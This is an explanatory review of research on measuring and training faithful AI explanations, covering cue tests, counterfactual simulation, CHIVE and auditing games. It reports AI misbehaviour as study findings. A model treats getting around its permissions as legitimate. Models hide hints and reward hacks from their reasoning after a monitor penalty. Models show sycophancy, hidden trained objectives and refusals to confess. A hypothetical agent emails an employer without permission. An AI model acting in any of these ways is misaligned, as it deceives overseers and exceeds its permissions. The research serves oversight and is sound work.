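*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) tested ways to detect sycophancy, lies, cheating on coding tasks and similar behaviour in a Qwen model. An activation oracle had an average AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.828 for a more capable model that read only the transcript. The oracle had no advantage on more serious behaviour either. But the study did not test the two together, so it cannot show whether combining them would work better. The observers also had to recognise what a model had done, rather than predict the effect of an edit.

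Anthropic already uses such tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in one recent card that a model regarded getting around its permissions as a legitimate strategy. This statement about the model's belief reassures a reader only if the model would have behaved differently without that belief, which is a prediction about an altered situation. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. They also note that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript, so readers generally cannot tell how much the tools added.

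## Can an explanation predict well and still be wrong about how the model decides?

Different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so an explanation can predict a model's decisions well while naming the wrong cause, as the rule about telephone numbers did.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from criminal justice. Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again depend on age and criminal history, not explicitly on race. But those features correlate with race in the data, so the explanation that the model predicts an arrest because the person is black could match its predictions fairly closely and still be false. An explanation can also omit a feature that the model uses. *How do I fool you?* (2019) describes a model built to use race and gender, and explanations that matched its predictions closely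 but omitted both. The aim was to test whether such explanations could mislead experts into trusting the model.

### The postcode example

In the earlier example, the bank's model decides by postcode, but its letters give low income as the reason. Suppose most low earners in the area live in the refused postcodes, so the two rules give the same decision for 90 of every 100 ordinary applicants. An observer who applies the income rule will predict 90% of those decisions correctly.

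Investigators then edit some applications so that the rules disagree. They move low earners to approved postcodes and high earners to refused ones, and leave everything else alone. The same observer now gets every prediction wrong. If d is the share of test inputs on which the two rules disagree, then

observer's accuracy = 1 − d

| Test inputs | Rules disagree | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary applicants | 10% | 90% |
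| Half ordinary, half edited to make the rules disagree | 55% | 45% |
| Only applicants edited to make the rules disagree | 100% | 0% |

The model and the explanation are the same in all three rows. Only the investigators' choice of inputs changes the score.

Better test inputs will expose a false explanation if it predicts the wrong decision for some input. They cannot help if the explanation describes a different mechanism that gives the same decisions as the model on every possible input. Two computer programs, for example, can sort lists by different methods and always return the same results. Someone who only wants to know whom the bank will refuse doesn't need to know which mechanism the model uses, but an engineer who wants to repair the model does, because a repair designed for the wrong mechanism may do nothing.

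Jacovi and Goldberg identified, but did not endorse, the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This assumption would be needed to conclude that an explanation that predicts a model's decisions also describes how the model makes them. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests based on outputs measure only whether a model's answers are consistent with its explanations. They consider consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because the parts of a model that produce its answers may differ from the parts that produce its explanations.

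The strength of the objection depends on what researchers claim. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, and state that they do not mean an account of the model's internal computation. The objection therefore doesn't apply to their claim. It is stronger against Mayne and colleagues, who treat improved prediction as a measure of faithfulness.

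Even an explanation that correctly names the postcode may leave open the most important question, which is whether the model uses it to infer race. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) contrasts a bank that uses postcodes this way with one that favours a set of suburbs unrelated to race. The two banks may be hard to distinguish from statistics on their decisions, so the paper's method is to search the classifier's code for an intermediate step that stands in for race.

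### Where should the test inputs come from?

Mayne and colleagues write that the validity of a prediction test depends on which cases it uses. They used pairs of similar records from real datasets because invented records can be absurd. For example, an earlier method of editing concepts produced medically inconsistent patients when they applied it to breast-cancer records. But real records also preserve the correlations that let a false explanation predict well. In the bank's files, only about one applicant in ten would show that income is the wrong reason.

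Chen and colleagues had language models write new questions based on each explanation, which is a good way to expose a false reason. In the bank example, a new question would give the same applicant a higher salary, and the model would still refuse her. The method is less good at exposing omissions. If the model refused both low earners and people from certain postcodes, but the explanation mentioned only income, the questions might never vary the postcode.

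That study also calculated precision only on the questions whose answers people could infer from the explanations, which were 59% of the generated yes/no questions. The other 41% did not lower an explanation's score. Since precision averaged about 80%, the explanations led to a correct prediction for roughly 47 of every 100 questions.

CHIVE uses single edits, which separate correlated features directly. Changing only the postcode would show that the income explanation is wrong. But single edits can miss causes when either one is enough to produce the decision. Suppose the model refuses anyone who has a low income or lives in a listed postcode, and an applicant meets both conditions. Changing either one alone leaves the refusal in place, so an investigator might conclude that neither matters. Mayne and colleagues allowed two features to differ partly because single changes do not test how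 features interact.

CHIVE's thresholds and filters narrow the range of cases further. A behaviour that occurs in 40% of responses can fall by at most 40 percentage points, so even an edit that eliminates it does not meet the 50-point threshold for a true claim. The final test also kept a smaller share of the original claims about the more capable model, 27% for Qwen3.5-397B compared with 37% for Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to larger models having fewer behaviours with a concrete cause. A test limited to such behaviours may therefore cover less of what models do as they improve.

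A fourth approach is to look for inputs that observers get wrong. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, had a language model write related questions, for example by replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance. They kept the questions on which the target model and the observer disagreed about the correct answer. The observer then had to rely on the target model's reasoning, because its own answer would not match. In the bank example, this method would select the well-paid applicants whom the model refuses because of their address.

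But the resulting test depends on the observer used to build it, and a stronger one might find different cases surprising. Some disagreements will also be random slips that no explanation could have helped predict. A low score on these inputs therefore shows little about ordinary use.

Chen and colleagues recommend that users and developers test explanations on the inputs they care about. A bank forecasting next month's refusals should use ordinary applicants. An investigator looking for discrimination needs pairs of applicants who differ in postcode and as little else as possible.

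### Why a good average is not a guarantee

Even a perfect score leaves room for rare failures. Suppose an observer makes n independent predictions and gets them all right. The highest failure rate p that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 correct predictions, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 in every million decisions. This limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, so the rate could be higher on inputs chosen by someone searching for exceptions.

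Parcalabescu and Frank mention sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. An observer who believes such a model always writes safe code will predict it correctly on every test without the trigger. More such tests will only make the observer more confident in this false belief.

Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their score, as an average, may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. They also count the explanations that misled all five observers, which helps because a positive average can hide such cases, but this count covers only the records they sampled. CHIVE is even less suited to finding rare dangers, because it is limited to behaviours that appear in at least 30% of responses to a prompt.

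Karvonen and colleagues defend their test as a proxy for cases where developers can't run a clean experiment. Developers most need explanations in those cases, for example to find out whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. Nobody can score such explanations, so researchers have to use similar cases with known answers. If a tool fails on those, there is little reason to trust it on the harder ones. Success is weaker evidence, because the tool may work only for causes that an edited prompt can reveal.

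### When a faithful explanation does not help

An explanation can also be right about the model but fail the test because the observer can't use it. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) uses the example of a decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of questions about the input. A person can understand the whole of a small tree, but a tree that asks ten yes/no questions in a row can have 1,024 endpoints, too many to remember. An observer given the ten answers that led to one decision would have an accurate explanation of it, but little idea of what the tree does with inputs that reach the other 1,023 endpoints.

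Using a computer as the observer solves this problem, but the explanations that score well may not be useful to people. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) scores explanation methods by how well a simple predictor built from their output matches the original model. The paper acknowledges that a method could spread its information over forty features, score well and still be useless to a practitioner.

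A faithful explanation can also lead to a wrong prediction when the reader's knowledge differs from the model's. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that explains an answer by stating that omnivores can use chopsticks. A reader who knows that pigs are omnivores will expect it to answer yes to "Can pigs use chopsticks?" If the model wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores, it can answer no without contradicting its explanation. The test would count the reader's wrong prediction against the explanation, although the model's error about pigs caused it.

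So neither a failed prediction nor a successful one proves whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that perfect faithfulness is an unrealistic standard because an explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and must depart from the model's reasoning somewhere. They propose measuring how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks or regions of the input space. This would at least prevent a bank from relying on the income rule for applicants on whom nobody had tested it.

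### Intervening on the input

Other tests are meant to show more directly what affected a decision, but their results conflict. Sun therefore calls measuring faithfulness an open validation problem.

ICE, the test by Basu and Chakraborty described earlier, measures how much of a model's confidence remains when it sees only an explanation's highest-ranked words. If s is the model's confidence in its original answer, then

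share of confidence kept = (s with only those words − s with no text) ÷ (s with the full text − s with no text)

In one example, a model labels "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a confidence of 0.78. Its confidence is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 with no text. The two words keep (0.72 − 0.50) ÷ (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the confidence that the full text adds.

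Such a test could catch the false income explanation even on ordinary applicants. If investigators kept an applicant's income and removed her postcode, the model's confidence should fall, because it used the postcode to decide. An observer who predicted the decision correctly from her income would never discover that. Basu and Chakraborty found that 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method did worse than random selection. One explanation of the film review highlighted "a" and "movie".

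It is difficult to decide what should replace the missing information. The 44-point gap described earlier, between deleting words and replacing them, came from one Llama 3.2 model's explanations based on attention weights. Explanations based on gradients scored about 83% to 84% either way, so the attention method looked slightly better than the gradient method with deletion and far worse with replacement. On long film reviews, the effect reversed, and the same model's attention explanations scored 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement.

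Gaps this large are rare. The median gap across 21 comparisons on short texts was 1.7 points, and a Qwen model's two scores were almost identical on the task that produced the 44-point gap. Basu and Chakraborty sensibly recommend reporting both scores and trusting results more when the two agree. But agreement between two artificial ways of removing words is weaker evidence than a test on realistic inputs.

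Parcalabescu and Frank estimate how much each input word contributes to the model's answer and to its explanation, then measure how closely the two patterns match. If the bank's model relied on the postcode to decide but on income to write its letter, the patterns would differ. The comparison doesn't use an edited input, although estimating the contributions still involves hiding words at random. When they ran this measure and several older tests on 11 open models and five tasks, the results varied widely. They don't claim that their own measure establishes faithfulness either.

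### What would justify a claim about mechanism?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose a standard for claims instead of another score. They want researchers to specify the quantity they are trying to estimate, the interventions that would reveal it, and the rival explanations they cannot tell apart with the available evidence.

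Joshi and colleagues draw on a ladder of causal questions devised by computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung concerns association, the next the effects of interventions, and the highest what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that refuses harmful requests.

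| Evidence about some of the model's activations | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| They predict whether the model will refuse | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing them changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work against new ways of tricking the model |
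| For one prompt that tricked the model, a specific change would have caused a refusal | The change would have worked on that prompt | It would work on other prompts |

The postcode problem can also arise inside the model, where activations might predict refusal perfectly but have no influence on it, because an earlier layer could affect both. Counterfactual simulation can support claims about interventions, which are on the middle rung of the ladder. When CHIVE measures how editing a prompt changes the rate of a behaviour over 30 responses, the result supports a claim about what the edit does, but not about the internal steps that produce the effect.

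Joshi and colleagues illustrate the limits of a test with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which an observer can tell apart only with a magnet, not by looking at them or weighing them. Similarly, the income and postcode rules are hard to tell apart until someone changes one feature without the other.

Even with access to a model's internals, an observer can find several explanations that fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they also required an algorithm to match the network's internal causes and effects, more than one algorithm still qualified.

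These networks are far simpler than a language model, and larger ones may have more structure that narrows the choice of explanation. Still, the result makes the objection to prediction tests a weaker reason to prefer internal tests, because several explanations can pass either kind of test. Internal interventions also require access that an outside investigator may not have, but they can reject explanations that predict every output correctly.

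### Cue tests and the dispute over them

A cue test avoids much of this uncertainty because the investigator introduces the cause. Parcalabescu and Frank give the example of a multiple-choice question about the value of 3!, which is 6. The model answers correctly until the investigator adds a suggestion that the answer is 3. The model then writes that 3! = 3 and gives the suggested answer. Since only the suggestion changed, it probably caused the switch, and an explanation that doesn't mention it omits a decisive influence.

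In 2025, Anthropic reported that two models usually did not mention such hints in their chains of thought, even when the hint indicated that they had obtained the answer without authorisation. Chains of thought that omitted the hints were longer on average than those that mentioned them, so a preference for brevity does not explain the omissions.

Mayne and colleagues chose a different measure because they think hints rarely change the newest models' answers. They call this the vanishing signal problem and cite the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, in which Anthropic said it had no viable dedicated test of faithful reasoning.

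A replication published in August 2026 tested thirty models, including ten Claude models, with six kinds of hint, and found that every model still sometimes switched to a wrong answer because of a hint. Newer Claude models switched less often than the older ones in Anthropic's study, but far more often than the "essentially not at all" that an earlier system card reported for some settings. When ten example questions marked the correct option with a black square and the test question marked a wrong one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the marked option on 24% of the eligible questions. The newest GPT models in the replication followed wrong hints especially often and rarely mentioned them.

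The replication has the better evidence on whether hints still change answers. Mayne and colleagues are right that the signal is weaker in some models, which makes comparisons harder. A model that almost never follows a hint provides few cases to judge, and those cases may be unusual.

Judging whether a model has admitted using a hint is also hard. The replication could not reproduce the original figures for DeepSeek-R1, and the model that judged the answers seems to be part of the reason. Claude 3 Opus found far fewer admissions than Claude Opus 4.8 in the same transcripts. Young (2026) likewise argues in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* that a single figure, such as the widely cited 39% for DeepSeek-R1, is not an objective property of the model. Many newer models also show only a summary of their reasoning, so an admission may be missing because the summary left it out.

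All thirty models were also more likely to admit using a hint when it was wrong than when it was correct, by a median of 34 percentage points. When the hint was correct, some models may have solved the question on a second attempt without needing it. Removing questions that a model could sometimes solve unaided still left a difference of 19 points, though many models had few questions with correct hints.

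Critics also dispute whether omitting a hint makes a chain of thought unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a short account of a vast parallel computation must leave things out, so one that omits a hint may be only incomplete. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed a cue test passed other tests of faithfulness. Allowing more computation for reasoning raised the share of hints mentioned to as much as 90% in some settings. The paper also found that an unmentioned hint could still influence the answer through the written reasoning. Parcalabescu and Frank add that a model may not recognise the hint as something to report.

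The distinction between an incomplete explanation and an unfaithful one matters less to an observer trying to predict the model's answers. If a hint changed the answer and the explanation gives no sign of it, the observer will probably mispredict the model's answer without the hint. Hase and Potts score cue tests this way. Their observer reads the model's reasoning and predicts its answer without the cue, so the reasoning has to show correctly whether the cue influenced the answer.

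A cue test covers only the influences an investigator has thought to plant. Explanations from a bank's model could acknowledge every planted cue and still omit the influence of the postcode. Hase and Potts describe their cues as somewhat artificial and better suited to studying faithfulness than to measuring how well people could monitor a real system. Success with cues also may not carry over to ordinary questions, since their training method improved prediction by 35 points on cues but only 2 points on more general questions.

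## What happens when models are trained to pass the test?

In nearly all the tests described so far, the target model had not been trained to do well. But once investigators can score explanations automatically, developers can use the score as a training reward. Ideally, the model would learn to describe its decisions more accurately, but training can also raise the score without improving the explanations.

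Suppose the bank trains its loan model in this way. Before training, observers correctly predict 70 of 100 decisions without the model's letters and 82 with them. Afterwards, they predict 85 without the letters and 90 with them. The score with letters has risen by 8 points because the model has become easier to predict, even though the letters have become less useful and now add 5 points instead of 12.

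### A game with a penalty for giving away the answer

Hase and colleagues tried this kind of training in 2020, alongside their leakage-adjusted score. They trained two models together in a game. The first model answered questions and explained its answers, and the second, the observer, learned to predict those answers. The first model received a higher reward when the observer predicted well.

The easiest way to win such a game is to restate the answer in the explanation, so the reward included a penalty for that:

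reward = α × p(answer, given question and explanation) − (1 − α) × p(answer, given explanation alone)

Here p is the probability the observer gives to the model's actual answer, and α sets the balance between the two terms. With α = 0.5, if an explanation only repeats the answer, the observer might be 99% sure with or without the question, and the reward is zero. If the observer is 95% sure with the question but only 60% sure without it, the reward is 0.175.

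The penalty reduced leakage somewhat. For one model that answered everyday-knowledge questions, the share of explanations that leaked the answer fell from 85.6% to 75.2%. But only one of four changes in the leakage-adjusted score was statistically significant. That change raised a model's score from −15.8 to −10.1, so its explanations still did more harm than good on that measure. A second training method, reinforcement learning, was unstable and lowered another model's score from −1.3 to −9.2.

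### Counterfactual simulation training, step by step

In February 2026, Hase and Potts published a method that rewards a chain of thought for helping an observer predict the model's answer to a different question. The method has five steps:

1. **Pair the inputs.** Each question gets a partner. In one setting, the original question contains a planted cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the partner is the same question without it. In the other, a language model writes a related question.
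2. **Collect answers.** The target model answers both questions, with reasoning.
3. **Score the reasoning.** An observer reads the original question, reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer to the partner question. The observer also makes this prediction without the reasoning.
4. **Rewrite the failures.** If the reasoning led to a wrong prediction, an untrained copy of the target model rewrites it, for example to state openly that the cue decided the answer. The copy gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the observer predicts correctly.
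5. **Train on the contrast.** The target model learns to produce the successful reasoning and avoid the unsuccessful reasoning.

The developers repeat steps 2 to 5 for up to six rounds. Leaving out a small constant, the loss that training reduces is

loss = −R × log p(good) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(bad))

where p(good) and p(bad) are the probabilities that the model produces the successful and unsuccessful versions. The weight R is 5 when the reasoning corrected a prediction that would otherwise have been wrong, or spoiled one that would have been right.

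This reward does not discourage the model from following a cue. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and the prompt adds that the user thinks it was not. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answers that it was acceptable, but answers that it was wrong when the user's opinion is removed. Before training, the model's reasoning described the act as minor and did not present the opinion as a reason. After training, the model gave reasons why the act was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response "to align with your perspective". It was just as sycophantic as before, but an observer could now tell from its reasoning that it was following the user's opinion.

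### Large gains on cues, small ones elsewhere

Hase and Potts measured the 35-point improvement on planted cues, mentioned earlier, with the G-mean, which combines how often the observer detects a cue's influence with how often it avoids false alarms:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

The researchers chose the G-mean because plain accuracy would be misleading. If cues change 16% of answers, an observer who never suspects a cue is right 84% of the time but has a G-mean of zero. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, training raised the detection rate from 12% to 87% and kept false alarms below 3%. Across four datasets, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points.

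Prompting the model for better explanations helped much less than training did. The best of four prompts, which described exactly how the test worked, raised a large Qwen model's G-mean by 11 points, compared with 36 from training. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer made little difference.

The improvement also carried over to new questions of the same kind. After a smaller OpenAI model was trained on cues in general-knowledge questions, its G-mean rose by 35 points on science questions and 47 on medical exam questions. The models also improved on cues they had not seen in training.

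It did not extend to cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. These changed the Qwen model's answers almost as often as cues in favour of an option did (18% against 22%). But training on them raised the G-mean only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour. The model learned the training examples perfectly and still failed on new ones. Hase and Potts suspect that the cause is negation, which language models have had trouble with before.

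Training on cues did not help with the general questions, and training on the general questions did not help with cues. Even on the general questions, training on them brought only the 2-point gain mentioned earlier. A further experiment suggests why. Hase and Potts moved the cue from the original question to its partner, so that the model would have to explain in advance how it would react to a cue it had not seen. The model guessed which cue to discuss. If it wrote about a comment in the answer key and the partner question quoted a professor, its reasoning was useless to the observer. A related question can differ from the original in many ways, so the model usually cannot predict which part of its reasoning the observer will need.

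### Better explanations or more consistent answers?

Even the 2 points do not come entirely from better explanations. The evidence is what Hase and Potts call the outcome-only baseline, the predictions the observer makes without the reasoning. This baseline should not change if training improves only the reasoning.

On the cue tests it did. On the general questions, the results split:

| Questions | What happened to predictions |
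|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | The advantage from reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points |
| Whether a claim is justified | The advantage grew from 1.5 to 3 points |
| Everyday moral judgements | The baseline rose too, which accounts for the gain |
| Law | The baseline rose too, which accounts for the gain |
| General knowledge | Accuracy fell slightly with and without the reasoning |

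On the moral and legal questions, the model had started to answer related questions more consistently, so its original answer made the next one easier to predict. That consistency may be good in itself, but a developer who looked only at the observer's final accuracy would have wrongly concluded that training had made the reasoning more informative. Where training did make the reasoning more informative, the extra benefit was between 1 and 2 points.

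### Using CHIVE's experiments as training data

Cues are unusually easy to explain because one known feature changes one known answer. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used two methods to train models on the experiments from CHIVE, the system that edits prompts to find the causes of surprising behaviour.

In the first, a model was given its own transcript and a proposed edit, and learned to predict, yes or no, whether the edit would change its behaviour. Qwen3-8B trained on 36,824 such claims. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B trained on 40,368 claims from investigations it had run on itself, so copying a stronger investigator could not explain any improvement.

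Karvonen and colleagues then asked both models whether removing a hint would change their answer, a task the training had not covered. The correct answer was yes in half the cases. The accuracies below are calculated from the published rates of correct detections and false alarms.

| Model | Kind of hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8, from the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
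| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion on a personal dispute | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | Cue in an exam question | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion on a personal dispute | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Cue in an exam question | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Both models improved on both kinds of hint. Before training, Qwen3-8B had answered yes to nearly everything and the larger model had mostly answered no, so part of the improvement came from learning that both answers occur. The training also carried over to claims about transcripts from PETRI, an automated tool that provokes models into misbehaving. This is wider generalisation than Hase and Potts found, and the variety of CHIVE's examples probably helped. However, a model that answers yes or no about an edit is not explaining anything, since someone has to think of the edit first and could then run it to get the answer.

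The other kind of training had a more useful aim: teaching the model to write a full report on why it had behaved as it did, listing causes and an experiment to support each. These reports are the explanations mentioned earlier that helped weak observers and misled strong ones. The trained models proposed specific experiments with great confidence and were often wrong. Believing them did little harm to weak observers, who predicted poorly anyway, but strong observers had usually read the transcript well enough to do better without the reports.

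The failure is cruder with the hints, where Qwen3-8B learned to cite the user's opinion almost regardless of whether it had changed the answer. Before training, when asked why it had agreed with the user, the model cited the opinion about 1% of the time. After training, it did so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and in 82% of the cases where it had not. A test that counted only admissions would have shown a large improvement. The larger model did learn to distinguish the two cases somewhat, and its accuracy over both kinds of hint rose from 59% to 68%.

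These models' failure shows that examples of well-tested explanations are not enough to teach a model to produce its own. The models learned by imitating reports and were not rewarded for being useful to an observer, so the result doesn't show what would happen if developers trained open-ended explanations directly on the prediction score.

### Penalising how the reasoning looks

Developers can also put pressure on written reasoning by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the model's chain of thought. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts, such as getting a program past its tests without solving the problem.

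Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in proportion to the signs of hacking in the solutions, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

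In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the direction is what one would expect. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, explain that when developers penalise whatever a monitor flags, they may reinforce the misbehaviour it misses. As a result, a monitor that catches misbehaviour early in training can fail to catch it by the end.

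Counterfactual simulation training also optimises a model's reasoning, but with a different incentive. Google's penalty depended on what the reasoning contained, so a model could avoid it by leaving out an incriminating remark. Hase and Potts reward reasoning that leads to a correct prediction of the model's behaviour on other inputs, so hiding a decisive cue or inventing one lowers the reward.

This protection could easily disappear if developers combined the two. Suppose the bank rewards its model for admitting that it used a postcode, while a separate monitor reads the reasoning and penalises the use of postcodes. The model can avoid the penalty by not mentioning the postcode, and whether it does will depend on whether the reward or the penalty is larger. Hu and colleagues suggest getting around this by confining what a model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters,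 then deleting those parameters after training. In their experiments, this also prevented some cheating that the monitors had missed, but they have tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

### Earning the reward without explaining better

Training could make a model easier to predict by making it simpler. For example, a loan model that refused everybody would be perfectly predictable. The outcome-only baseline would reveal this, because observers would predict the decisions just as well without the letters. Developers should also check the model's accuracy on its real task. In most of the experiments by Hase and Potts, task accuracy fell by only 1 or 2 points.

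Rewarding the gain over the baseline, instead of raw accuracy, can encourage the model to follow cues. An explanation can correct a prediction only if the observer would otherwise have been wrong. In the cue setting, that mostly happens when the cue has changed the answer. Giving those cases a large weight therefore rewards the model for following the cue as well as for admitting to it. Hase and Potts warn that a weight above 5 can make the model follow cues more often. At 5, the rate stayed roughly constant in sufficiently large models. A bank that trained its model this way might end up with one that follows stranger rules and explains them openly, so the bank would need to compare the model's decisions before and after training.

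Karvonen and colleagues tried to prevent such changes by adding a penalty whenever the trained model's ordinary responses drifted from the original's. This kept the difference about as small as that caused by storing the model's weights at lower precision. The penalty didn't improve the model's predictions about itself, but it means developers could add this kind of training at the end with little change to the behaviour they had already tested.

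**Leaking the answer.** A model that cannot score by repeating its original decision can still anticipate the next question. After training, the reasoning in the examples from Hase and Potts often gave the answer the model would have reached without the cue, then explained why the model was departing from it. An observer only has to copy that answer. The leaked information is true and useful in this case, so calling it cheating would be harsh. But a model may learn to answer the one follow-up question its developers always ask. Testing it on a different kind of question reveals this, and the failure to transfer between cues and general questions suggests that it happened here to some degree. Showing the observer only the explanation, as in the 2020 game, measures how much of the score can be earned without understanding the case.

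**Suiting one observer.** Two models that train together may settle on phrases that mean little to anyone else. Hase and colleagues raised this concern about their own game. They had already found that people were better than models at predicting people's answers from explanations, while models were better at predicting other models' answers, with an average difference of 12.8 points. Hase and Potts reduced the risk by using an observer that does not learn during training, but the target model could still adapt to that particular observer.

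The comparison of training methods gives some reason for concern. With reinforcement learning alone, without the rewriting step, results depended heavily on the choice of observer, and most choices worked badly. Even with an observer that worked well, the G-mean on unfamiliar cues levelled off at about 67%, compared with 81% with rewriting, and the average chain of thought grew from 137 words to 187. With rewriting, the length hardly changed and several different observers worked well. A stricter check would be to train with one observer and test with others of varying strength, including people.

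## Can the test be used to audit language-model agents?

A language-model agent works on a task over many steps. At each step it reads what has happened so far, writes some reasoning and calls a tool, such as a web browser or a command line. Suppose the bank replaces its loan model with an agent that reads each application, looks up credit records, emails applicants for missing payslips and then approves or refuses the loan. The agent then emails an applicant's employer without permission, and the bank wants to know why it did so and whether it would do it again.

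Agents are harder to predict than the models in most of the tests so far. A loan decision has two possible values, but an agent can send any email to anybody. Errors also compound over a run. An observer who predicts each step correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, will get all 50 steps of a run right only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Because a language model's outputs are partly random, an early difference can change the rest of a run, so investigators need many reruns to measure how often an agent does something. Each rerun takes far more computation than a one-word answer. An agent that explores its surroundings may also notice that they are artificial and behave differently.

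### Scoring predictions of free text

Even without tools, a model that writes freely can give too many possible answers to list. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, by Marvin Limpijankit and colleagues at Columbia University, handles this by splitting explanations into separate points. For example, if a model explains that a news summary should include the key event, a reader can predict that its summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, even though the reader can't predict the exact wording.

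GPT-4 Turbo wrote an output and an explanation, split the explanation into points, and invented new inputs to which the explanation might apply. Three students per task then checked whether every point applied to each new input. If so, they counted how many of the points appeared in the model's new output:

precision = points that appear in the new output ÷ all points in the explanation

Suppose the explanation is that a summary should give the main decision, the reasons it succeeded and its outcomes. If the next summary leaves out the reasons, precision is 2 out of 3. The table compares news summaries with answers to patients' medical questions.

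| | News summaries | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, chain of thought | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Precision, explained afterwards | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Generality, chain of thought | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Generality, explained afterwards | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| New inputs to which the explanation applied | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |
| Explanations split correctly | 96% | 57% |

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skills, such as summarizing, better than they explain the use of knowledge, such as in medical advice. A small change to a medical question can change the advice completely. A model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up for longer, but tell her to stop taking a caffeine supplement if she mentions one. The prompts probably caused part of the difference between the two tasks, though, because they called for abstract explanations of summaries and specific explanations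 of medical advice.

As in the study by Chen and colleagues, nobody made predictions without the explanations, so these scores are not simulatability gains. An observer could guess from common sense alone, for example, that a summary will mention the key event.

Precision has another weakness that matters more for agents. It covers only what the explanation mentions. The bank's agent might explain that it checks income and credit records. If it did both on the next application and also emailed the applicant's employer, its explanation would still score 100%. An auditor who cares about such emails has to decide in advance to ask observers whether the agent will send them.

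### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game with a model whose hidden objective was to get high scores from the system that rated its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor.

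The study used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours. These included flattering users, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. Each model learned its behaviour from either example conversations or invented documents that described it, and was then trained in one of two ways not to confess. The auditor questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then listed ten guesses about the model's behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

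| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus the model's continuations of many raw texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages the model wrote in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose openings the auditor's side had written | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from PETRI, the automated tool that provokes misbehaviour | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering of the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

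The best tool raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points without reading the model's internals. All three methods that helped relied on a second model to produce a wide variety of prompts. They gave no improvement when the auditor had to write the prompts itself.

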